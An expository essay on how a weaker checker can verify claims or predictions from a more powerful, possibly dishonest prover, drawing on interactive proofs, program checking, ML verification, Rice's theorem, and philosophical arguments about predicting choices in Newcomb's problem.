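In an interactive proof, a checker with limited computing power questions a prover who may have unlimited power and may be lying. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, gives an example in which the prover is the wizard Merlin and the checker is King Arthur. Merlin has two graphs, G and H, which are networks of about 10,000 points joined by lines. He claims that they are really different, meaning that no relabeling of the points would turn one into the other. A list of all the possible relabelings wouldn't fit in the observable universe. Instead, Arthur does the following:

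1. He secretly picks G or H by tossing a coin, shuffles the labels and shows Merlin the result.
2. Merlin says which graph it came from.
3. They repeat this as often as Arthur likes.

If the graphs are different, Merlin can always answer correctly. If they are the same apart from their labels, the shuffled graph doesn't show which one Arthur picked, so Merlin has a 50 percent chance each time. After 20 correct answers, Arthur can be very confident that the graphs are different, although he couldn't have worked it out himself. He learns nothing else, since Merlin only tells him which graph he picked, which he already knows, and he couldn't use the answers to convince somebody else.

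Merlin must not know how the coin landed. Aaronson points out that if Merlin could look into Arthur's study, he would answer correctly even if the graphs were the same. Other proofs let the prover see each toss after it happens, and they can establish every statement that proofs with hidden tosses can. Even then, the prover must not know the later tosses when he answers, or he could prepare false answers to suit the later questions. A checker who questioned a being like Arbital's Omega, which can predict coin tosses, would need random numbers that it couldn't foresee, and she might have no way of being sure that she had them.

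### Shamir's theorem

In 1990, the computer scientist Adi Shamir, building on work by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, proved that IP = PSPACE. Roughly, this means that by questioning a prover, a checker with a reasonable amount of time and coins to toss can verify any answer that a computer could work out with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computer would take. "Reasonable" means that the time or memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. No interactive proof of this kind can settle a class of problems that needs more memory than that.

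In *The Fable of the Chessmaster*, Aaronson retells a story about a man who claims to know a winning strategy for White. A short series of random questions, each following up the last, can show whether he does. A skeptic in the story doubts that the claim can be checked, because even if the man won every day for a century, some untried sequence of moves might beat him. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain that the questions turn chess into a different game, in which the checker's best strategy is to move at random, so if the man can beat random moves in that game, he could beat any opponent.

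The new game is about polynomials, which are formulas made by adding and multiplying. A smaller problem of the kind discussed in *Interactive proofs* shows how it works. Suppose a light is on if switch x or switch y is on. Three of the four settings light it, but a dishonest prover claims that all four do. If 1 means on and 0 means off, the formula

x + y − xy

equals 1 when the light is on and 0 when it is off. The prover is therefore claiming that the formula's values for the four settings add up to 4. The checker proceeds as follows:

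1. She asks for the sum over both values of y, as a formula in x. The true answer is x + 1, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 3, which would give the lie away. So the prover sends something else, such as 2x + 1, whose values add up to 4.
2. She picks a random whole number from 0 to 100 for x, say 7. The prover's formula gives 15, and the true one gives 8. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so he had at most one chance in 101 of being lucky here.
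3. The prover must now defend the figure of 15. She asks for the original formula with x set to 7. The true answer is 7 − 6y, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 8. He sends 7 + y, whose values add up to 15.
4. She picks a random number for y, say 20. The prover's formula gives 27. She puts 7 and 20 into the original formula, gets −113 and knows that he lied.

The prover had at most about a 2 percent chance of deceiving the checker, and she can reduce that chance by repeating the questions. She could have tried all four settings of two switches herself. But 300 switches have more settings than there are atoms in the visible universe, and this method takes only 300 rounds. More complicated conditions give curves instead of straight lines, so she has to choose from a wider range of numbers. Shamir extended the method to statements such as "White has a move such that, whatever Black replies,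 White has another move…", which is how it applies to chess.

### Checking a program's answers

The prover can also be a computer program. *Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) describes program checkers, which test a program's answer to one question by running it on other, related questions. A checker accepts the answer if the program is right about everything, and very probably detects a fault if the answer is wrong. For example, when a program reports that two graphs are different, the checker can shuffle one of them at random and test whether the program can identify which graph it matches, as Arthur did with Merlin.

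A research summary on Grantome, a database of grants, presents program checking as a compromise between proving a whole program correct, which is hard, and ordinary testing, which provides no mathematical guarantee. A program checker guarantees only that it will probably catch a wrong answer to the question you asked, even if nobody has proved that the program works in general.

### Whether a person can be described exactly enough

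All these methods assume that the checker and the prover start with the same exactly specified input. Arthur and Merlin have the same two graphs, and *Interactive Proofs* (Beame, 2016) also begins with an input that both sides share. To prove in this way that Ann will take one box, a predictor would need an exact description of her and her surroundings, and rules that determine what happens next. The checker would have to know that the description was accurate.

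Nobody has such a description of a person. Even if the predictor had one, the checker would have to trust that the billions of numbers in it described Ann and not someone who would choose differently. If quantum events in the brain settle some choices, a complete description may be impossible to obtain. The checker also has no mathematical way to shuffle Ann, as it can a graph, into another person who must choose the same way.

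Neal's artificial player is the exception. If the checker has a copy of its program and starting state, and knows that it will receive no outside input, the player's choice is a mathematical question. If the program uses a reasonable amount of memory, the predictor could prove the answer to the checker, even if she couldn't run the program herself in the time available. She would still have to check that the machine in the deliberation room was running that program.

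When the player is human, a proof that the predictor did its calculations correctly doesn't show that its predictions are accurate. The predictor could run its simulation of Ann without a mistake and still be wrong because the simulation wasn't enough like her. Goldwasser and colleagues make a similar point about a client who pays a company to train a model. Existing methods can prove that the company did the promised computation, but the model may still be bad because the company used poor data or the training went badly.

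The checker can look for contradictions in forecasts that it can't yet prove or score. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, found a chess engine that gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions. The language model GPT-4 forecast that sports records would get better and then worse, which a record can't do. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record. A contradiction shows that at least one answer is wrong, even if nobody knows which. Finding no contradictions shows much less, because a predictor that gives everybody a 50 percent chance of one-boxing never contradicts itself, yet its forecasts don't distinguish one-boxers from two-boxers.

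### Checking that no better predictor exists

Random samples of players are much easier to obtain than an exact description of a player. Goldwasser and colleagues study what a checker can learn from such samples with help from a prover she doesn't trust. She wants to know whether a proposed prediction rule is nearly as good as the best rule in some family. Shafer (2026), in *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, presents this as a sale in which the seller says he trained his model on plenty of good data and invites the buyer to try it.

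The buyer can measure the model's error rate by testing it on a sample. If the rate is 15 percent, that might be the best anyone could do, or another rule might be wrong only 1 percent of the time. To find out for herself, she might have to search the whole family of rules.

The seller can sometimes save the buyer the search. Suppose each rule in the family has a cut-off age, and predicts one-boxing for everyone above it and two-boxing for everyone else. The seller tells the buyer that 15 percent of all players are under 30 and take one box, and another 15 percent are over 50 and take both. A rule with a cut-off of 30 or higher is wrong about everyone in the first group, and a rule with a lower cut-off is wrong about everyone in the second. Every rule in the family is therefore wrong about at least 15 percent of players. The buyer only has to check the two percentages on a sample, without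 trying any cut-offs.

Now suppose that the rule can have a different cut-off in each of d towns. The seller has to supply two percentages for every town, but the buyer can test whether the overall pattern fits his claims without estimating each percentage separately. Her test takes a number of samples proportional to about √d, while learning a rule that meets the same standard takes close to d samples. For 10,000 towns, √d is 100, though the actual numbers of samples are larger because these figures leave out constants and logarithms. The standard is fairly loose, since it allows an error rate of up to twice the lowest possible, plus a small margin.

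In another of their protocols, the prover can look up any case he chooses, while the checker sees only random ones. The checker asks him to look up several cases, including some whose answers she already knows. He can't tell which ones she knows, so he risks getting caught whenever he lies.

However, Goldwasser and colleagues also construct a family of rules for which a checker needs about as many random samples as a learner, whatever the prover tells her. Mutreja (2022) proves in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* that checking takes at least about √d samples in general, so a prover can't reduce the amount of data much further than in the example with the towns.

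A player who follows EDT doesn't need any of this to decide whether to take one box or both, because she only needs to know how often the predictor is right. It would matter if the predictor claimed that nobody could predict people better.

### Proving a method right in every case

Rice's theorem (1953) limits the fourth task. It implies that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program would make the right prediction in every possible case.

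To see why, suppose one program predicts perfectly for some kind of player, and let Q be any other program. A third program could run Q, ignore the result, and then make the same prediction as the first. This third program predicts perfectly if Q eventually stops, but never makes a prediction if Q runs forever. A procedure that could decide whether any given program is a perfect predictor could therefore decide whether any given program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every program.

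A faster computer wouldn't help, because the theorem applies to every computer, however much time and memory it has. If Omega works like a computer, it can't do the task either, so the checker would still have this difficulty if she had Omega's abilities.

The theorem doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is correct. Suppose some players follow Neal's suggestion and take one box if the digits of their phone number add up to an even number. A program counts the odd digits and predicts one box if the count is even. An even digit never changes whether the sum is odd or even, and an odd digit always does, so the program is right for every phone number. But the proof assumes that the players follow the rule. A player who adds up the digits wrongly, or decides at the last moment to take both boxes, can still make the prediction wrong.

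### Testing a claim to know everything

A checker can refute a claim of omniscience with one wrong answer that she recognizes as wrong, but to establish the claim she would have to rule out every gap in the being's knowledge with a finite number of questions. If she draws 3,000 random questions from an encyclopedia and the being answers them all correctly, it is probably wrong about fewer than one in 1,000 questions of that kind. But a being that knew everything except what Julius Caesar dreamed about on a certain night would have given the same answers.

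She also can't take a fair sample of all questions, because she can ask only questions she understands and score only answers that somebody can check. In effect, she would be testing whether the being was as good as Aaronson's genie.

Interactive proofs would let her check some answers that she could never work out herself, but Shamir's theorem limits which ones. A single prover that knew, for every program, whether it eventually stops couldn't prove all those answers to her this way. If two provers shared entangled quantum particles but couldn't communicate, she could question them separately, and they could convince her that a program eventually stops, however long it runs first. But they would have no general method for convincing her that a program never stops.

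In *Superior Beings*, first published in 1983, the political scientist Steven Brams (2007) uses game theory to ask how a being with supernatural qualities would act differently from us, and whether we could know. He uses "decidability" to mean that a person playing a game with such a being can tell that it is superior. In many games the person can't, because the being does no better than an ordinary player in its position would.

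Brams counts 57 two-player games of conflict in which each player has two options and no outcome is the one both like best. He considers three special powers, including the power to keep changing one's move after the other player has to stop. In 31 of the 57 games, none of these powers is effective.

A superior being may also prefer not to provide any evidence. Futility Closet's *The Revelation Game* (2016) describes one of Brams's games, in which the being decides whether to reveal itself and a person decides whether to believe in it. Each ranks the four outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), and the being's ranking comes first:

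| | The person believes | The person doesn't believe |
|---|---|---|
| The being reveals itself | 3, 4 | 1, 1 |
| The being stays hidden | 4, 2 | 2, 3 |

The being prefers to stay hidden whatever the person does. The person can work this out, so it is better for them not to believe. Both would have preferred that the being reveal itself and the person believe. This result depends on the preferences Brams gives the players, and a being that wanted people to trust its predictions would have different ones. But the safeguards described earlier, such as sealed forecasts and a complete register, require the predictor's cooperation. A being that refuses to cooperate may be a fraud, or may have its own reasons. In *Divine Games*, Brams (2024) argues that people should keep an open mind about a superior being whose behavior they can't distinguish from a human's.

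Brams stresses that his work isn't science and says he can't conceive of a scientific test of the supernatural. Omega's skill is easier to test because it affects what players find in the box. A being that knew everything would have the same record as one that was perfect only at predicting people's choices between boxes. A player can't tell from that record which one Omega is, but doesn't need to know to decide what to do with the boxes.

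## Checking the prediction about yourself before you choose

Suppose you want to find out whether the predictor is right about you before you choose. You have its data and a fast computer, so you try to work out its prediction. Someone who tried this for Ann might lack the data or the time. You face a further difficulty when you try it for yourself, because you can react to the answer. If you learn that the prediction was "one box" and then take both, you make it false.

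### When you can see the million

The difficulty is clearest when both boxes are transparent. The predictor still puts $1,000,000 in one of them, the prize box, only if it expects you to take that box alone. You therefore learn the prediction by looking, and you might respond in four ways. The last column below assumes that the predictor predicts correctly whenever a correct prediction is possible.

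| If you see the million | If the prize box is empty | Prediction that comes true | You leave with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the prize box | Take the prize box | "one box" | $1,000,000 |
| Take both | Take both | "both boxes" | $1,000 |
| Take the prize box | Take both | whichever it makes | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| Take both | Take the prize box | neither | $1,001,000 or $0 |

Someone who follows the bottom row is a contrary chooser. If the predictor predicts that she will take one box, she sees the million and takes both. If it predicts that she will take both, she sees an empty box and takes only that one. Either prediction would be wrong, and the predictor may know this. If it decides to leave the box empty, it can foresee that she will take only that box, but it can't use that knowledge to make its prediction right.

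Money alone doesn't give anyone a reason to be contrary, since taking only the empty box means giving up $1,000. A player who cares only about money and decides after looking takes both boxes whatever she sees. The predictor can easily foresee that, so it can have a perfect record even with transparent boxes if no contrary people play.

### Scriven's argument

An opaque box hides the prediction, but the philosopher Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argues that hiding it isn't enough if the chooser can work it out. He imagines someone for whom escaping prediction is worth more than the whole difference between her best and worst options. She knows all the information that the predictor uses, and she can calculate whatever follows from it before she has to choose. His proof is by contradiction:

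1. Suppose the information implies that she will take one box, and that she really will.
2. She has the same information, so she works out that the predictor expects her to take one box.
3. She wants to prove the predictor wrong, so she takes both, which contradicts the supposition.

The same reasoning applies if the information implies that she will take both boxes, so the information must imply either a false prediction or none. Keeping a prediction secret can often protect it, but that doesn't help here because the predictor has no correct prediction to hide.

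She could also try to escape prediction by tossing a coin, but with two options the predictor would still guess right half the time. Working out the prediction and doing the opposite succeeds every time. Scriven thinks she can defeat statistical predictions too. If the predictor concludes that she will take one box on 30 percent of occasions, she can do so on 70 percent. (This recipe fails if the predictor says 50 percent, but she could then take one box every time.)

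A third person who knows what the predictor expects could correctly predict that the chooser will do the opposite. Scriven replies that she can defy the third person instead, if she knows what that person knows and cares more about proving that person wrong. But with only two options, she can't prove both predictors wrong if they disagree, because one of them must be right.

### Whether both can finish calculating

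Lewis and Richardson objected in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966) that Scriven's proof needs two people to finish calculations that depend on each other. Suppose following someone's reasoning always takes one more step than doing the reasoning. If Ann can do 1,000 steps before she chooses, a predictor needs 1,001 steps to follow her. But Ann would need 1,002 steps to follow the predictor, two more than she can do.

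If the predictor can do more steps than Ann, it finishes calculating her choice before she can work out its prediction, so she never learns which prediction to defy. If Ann can do more, the predictor runs out of steps and has to guess. Its failure then shows only that it couldn't do enough steps to predict her. Lewis and Richardson see no reason to accept the Compatibility Premise, their name for the assumption that both can finish. Without that premise, Scriven's argument shows only that every predictor could meet someone able to defeat it, not that one person could defeat every predictor.

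People often suggest that the predictor should work out its prediction and then reverse it. Lewis and Richardson answer that Ann would duplicate the reversed prediction too, so she would defy the final prediction however many times the predictor reversed it.

The paper also considers an Ann who can calculate for as long as she needs. If she can have unlimited time, so can the predictor. Once either finished, the other could eventually finish too, and the Compatibility Premise would be true. If the premise is false, neither ever stops, and the paper denies that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

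This is a good reply when the box is opaque and the predictor is much more powerful than the player. Ann has plenty of time and paper, but if the predictor simulated her in detail, she can't repeat its work by hand. A simple predictor is easier to prove wrong. If Cassandra asks a contestant only whether she studies philosophy, the contestant can quickly work out the prediction and, if she is contrary, do the opposite.

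### Predictors inside and outside the universe

Lewis and Richardson's reply doesn't help a predictor whose prediction Ann can read, because she then has nothing to calculate. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, describe such a case. A predictor must write 0 or 1 on a slip of paper at a stated time. The chooser reads the slip and later picks 0 or 1 herself. Write P for the prediction and A for her action. The predictor succeeds if

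P = A,

but a contrary chooser makes sure that

A = not-P.

Together these give P = not-P, which has no solution, even for a predictor with unlimited computing power. A very fast predictor with no deadline could avoid the problem by waiting until the chooser no longer had time to react, but Rummens and Cuypers object that this would hardly count as predicting.

Rummens and Cuypers don't conclude that the chooser's action is undetermined. They distinguish an embedded predictor, which is part of the universe, from an external one, which isn't. An embedded predictor's writing on the slip is a physical event. If the universe is deterministic, its laws and earlier state settle everything that happens later, including both P and A, but nothing guarantees that the two will match.

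An external predictor's forecast isn't an event in the universe, so the laws don't determine it and the chooser can't react to it. An external predictor could foresee that the embedded predictor will write 0 and that the chooser will therefore pick 1, so it would forecast 1.

A predictor is always part of the universe, but its effect on what it predicts can be small enough to ignore for many purposes. Astronomers' calculations have some gravitational effect on Jupiter, but far too little to spoil a forecast of its orbit. When the forecast is about a person's choice, the predictor mainly has to keep it from reaching that person. According to the encyclopedia entry *self prediction*, it may be enough to make the prediction in a dungeon or on a distant planet. In Newcomb's problem, the opaque box hides the prediction from the chooser.

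Some predictions come true even when the chooser knows them. Rummens and Cuypers describe a "fatalist" who does whatever anyone predicts, so every announced prediction comes true. They think most people will defy a prediction only in some circumstances, such as when they learn that the predictor wants to manipulate them. A philosopher who has defended two-boxing for years might work out before choosing that the predictor expects her to take both boxes, and still take both.

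This kind of checking can be expensive for a follower of EDT. Once she knows what is in the opaque box, she should take both boxes. A predictor that foresees that she will check and then take both will leave the opaque box empty, and she will get $1,000. If she hadn't been able to work out the prediction, she would have taken only the opaque box and probably found the million.

### Why two devices can't both predict each other

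A contrary chooser has an unusual motive, but Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, finds a related limit that doesn't depend on motives or on the laws of physics. His results concern "inference devices", such as an astronomer with a telescope or a programmer with a computer, which can be set up to answer yes-or-no questions about the world.

Wolpert defines a device as a pair of functions, X and Y, on U, the set of all possible histories of the universe. X gives the device's set-up in each history, including the question it has to answer, and Y gives its answer. The device can infer a quantity if, for each value the quantity might have, some set-up guarantees that the device correctly answers whether the quantity has that value. The answer must be correct in every history with that set-up.

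No device can infer its own answer in this sense. It would need a set-up in which it correctly answers the question "Will your answer be no?", but both "yes" and "no" would be wrong. A faster computer or more time wouldn't help.

The result about two devices is less obvious. Suppose Omega and Ann are both inference devices, and each of Omega's set-ups can occur together with each of Ann's. Wolpert calls such devices "distinguishable". If Omega can infer Ann's answer, the possibilities might look like this:

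| Question for Omega | Ann's set-up A | Ann's set-up B |
|---|---|---|
| Will Ann say yes? | Omega: yes; Ann: yes | Omega: no; Ann: no |
| Will Ann say no? | Omega: yes; Ann: no | Omega: no; Ann: yes |

Ann's and Omega's answers always agree in the top row and always differ in the bottom row. For Ann to infer Omega's answer, she would need one column in which the answers always agree and another in which they always differ. But every column, however many there are, crosses both rows, so it contains one agreement and one disagreement. Wolpert illustrates the argument with a grid of purple and yellow particles, and proves in general that no two distinguishable devices can infer each other.

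If the set-up of one device limits how the other can be set up, the two may be able to infer each other. Wolpert also defines "strong inference", which resembles one computer's ability to run another's programs. A device that strongly infers another can force the other into any set-up and still answer correctly about what the other will conclude. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) restates the result that no two devices can strongly infer each other, whether or not they are distinguishable.

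None of this shows that a perfect Newcomb predictor is impossible. Wolpert proves that for any single quantity, including your choice between the boxes, some possible device can infer it. His impossibility theorem rules out a pair of distinguishable devices that are each certain to be right about the other's answer, which Newcomb's problem doesn't require. In Neal's version, players know everything about the arrangement except the actual prediction, so the predictor can foresee the player's choice even if the player can't work out the prediction.

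The theorem also concerns guaranteed answers, although Wolpert derives separate limits for probabilistic devices. The theorem doesn't stop a player who has decided to take one box from inferring that a 99 percent accurate predictor probably expected this. But she can't use that inference to check the predictor, because she has already assumed the accuracy she wants to test.

### Whether the problem contradicts itself

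Some people think these difficulties make Newcomb's problem meaningless. *Dude, it's like you read my mind* calls them "the Wittgensteins" and gives their argument that you would have no free will if the predictor were real, so you wouldn't be making a choice. Rummens and Cuypers reject the link between freedom and unpredictability. If someone correctly predicts that you will help your neighbor fix a shed, and you see no good reason not to help, the prediction doesn't make you less free. A computer that always outputs the opposite of its input will defeat any prediction of its output that it receives as input, but that doesn't give it free will.

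Another argument is that the problem leads to an endless regress. Slezak reports that Maitzen and Wilson argued in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress* (2003) that the puzzle depends on an infinitely long proposition that nobody can understand. Slezak describes a similar loop in the player's reasoning. You think about what the predictor will do, but the predictor is thinking about what you will do, which includes your thoughts about the predictor, and so on.

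A player can apply either decision theory without following this loop, and a predictor that relies on categories doesn't follow it either. An endless description can also have a definite answer. For example, if a number equals 1 plus half of itself, you can keep replacing "itself" with the full description forever, but the number is still 2.

Slezak thinks the proposition is intelligible but paradoxical, like the liar's sentence "This sentence is false." He calls the predictor a demon and represents the player's decision as "I choose the opposite of whatever the demon predicts." Since the demon predicts whatever the player chooses, this becomes "I choose the opposite of whatever I choose." In his view, the player is playing against herself, and neither choice is right.

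That is a real contradiction, but it depends on assuming that the player wants to do the opposite of what is predicted. A committed one-boxer wants to match the prediction, and a two-boxer takes both boxes whatever the prediction is. Someone who hopes to outwit the predictor wants it to predict one box so that she can take both and leave with $1,001,000. She doesn't want to take one box when it predicts both, because she would leave with nothing. The player also doesn't know the prediction, so she can't reliably choose its opposite.

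Slezak proposes a way to set up the problem in a laboratory. In Benjamin Libet's experiments, scalp electrodes detected brain activity about 400 milliseconds before people were conscious of deciding. A computer could use that signal to fill or empty the opaque box before the player was aware of her choice. If this worked, the arrangement would be possible no matter how confused the player felt. Neal objects that leaving less than half a second between prediction and choice is ridiculous, since players are supposed to have ample time to reconsider.

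Levi made a more modest point, which Slezak quotes as "deliberation crowds out prediction". He thought that a person who is still deliberating can't coherently assign probabilities to her own options. If he is right, you can't forecast your own choice as you would any other event. But you can still learn from a past record how often one-boxers and two-boxers found the million, though not which of the two you will be.

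### Who can still check the prediction

You can't be sure of confirming a prediction about yourself before you choose, because you can react to what you find. Greater intelligence wouldn't remove that ability. If Omega itself had to choose between transparent boxes, it could see what had been predicted and do the opposite, and then no predictor could be right about it.

A much less capable person can check the same prediction without contradiction, as long as the choice doesn't depend on what that person learns. Ann's friend can open a sealed copy of the forecast in another room, wait for Ann to choose, and see whether the forecast was right. With Neal's artificial player, the friend may be able to confirm the forecast before the player chooses. Ann can open the envelope herself once her choice is irrevocable.

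Schlesinger (1977), in *The Unpredictability of Some Human Choices*, denies that any evidence could establish the predictor's skill. The contrary chooser, who does the opposite of whatever she learns was predicted, doesn't justify that conclusion. Her case shows that some predictions would fail if people learned them before choosing, but when nobody does, a checker can count how many predictions were right.

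The checker has to keep the conditions of the test in mind. Scriven imagines a device that predicts perfectly during a trial period. That success gives a contrary chooser who can see the device's readings a reason to treat them as predictions, and she can then defy them, making the device fail. Similarly, a predictor might be right about all of 100 players when the prize box is opaque. If two of those players are contrary and the box becomes transparent, the predictor can't be right about more than 98.
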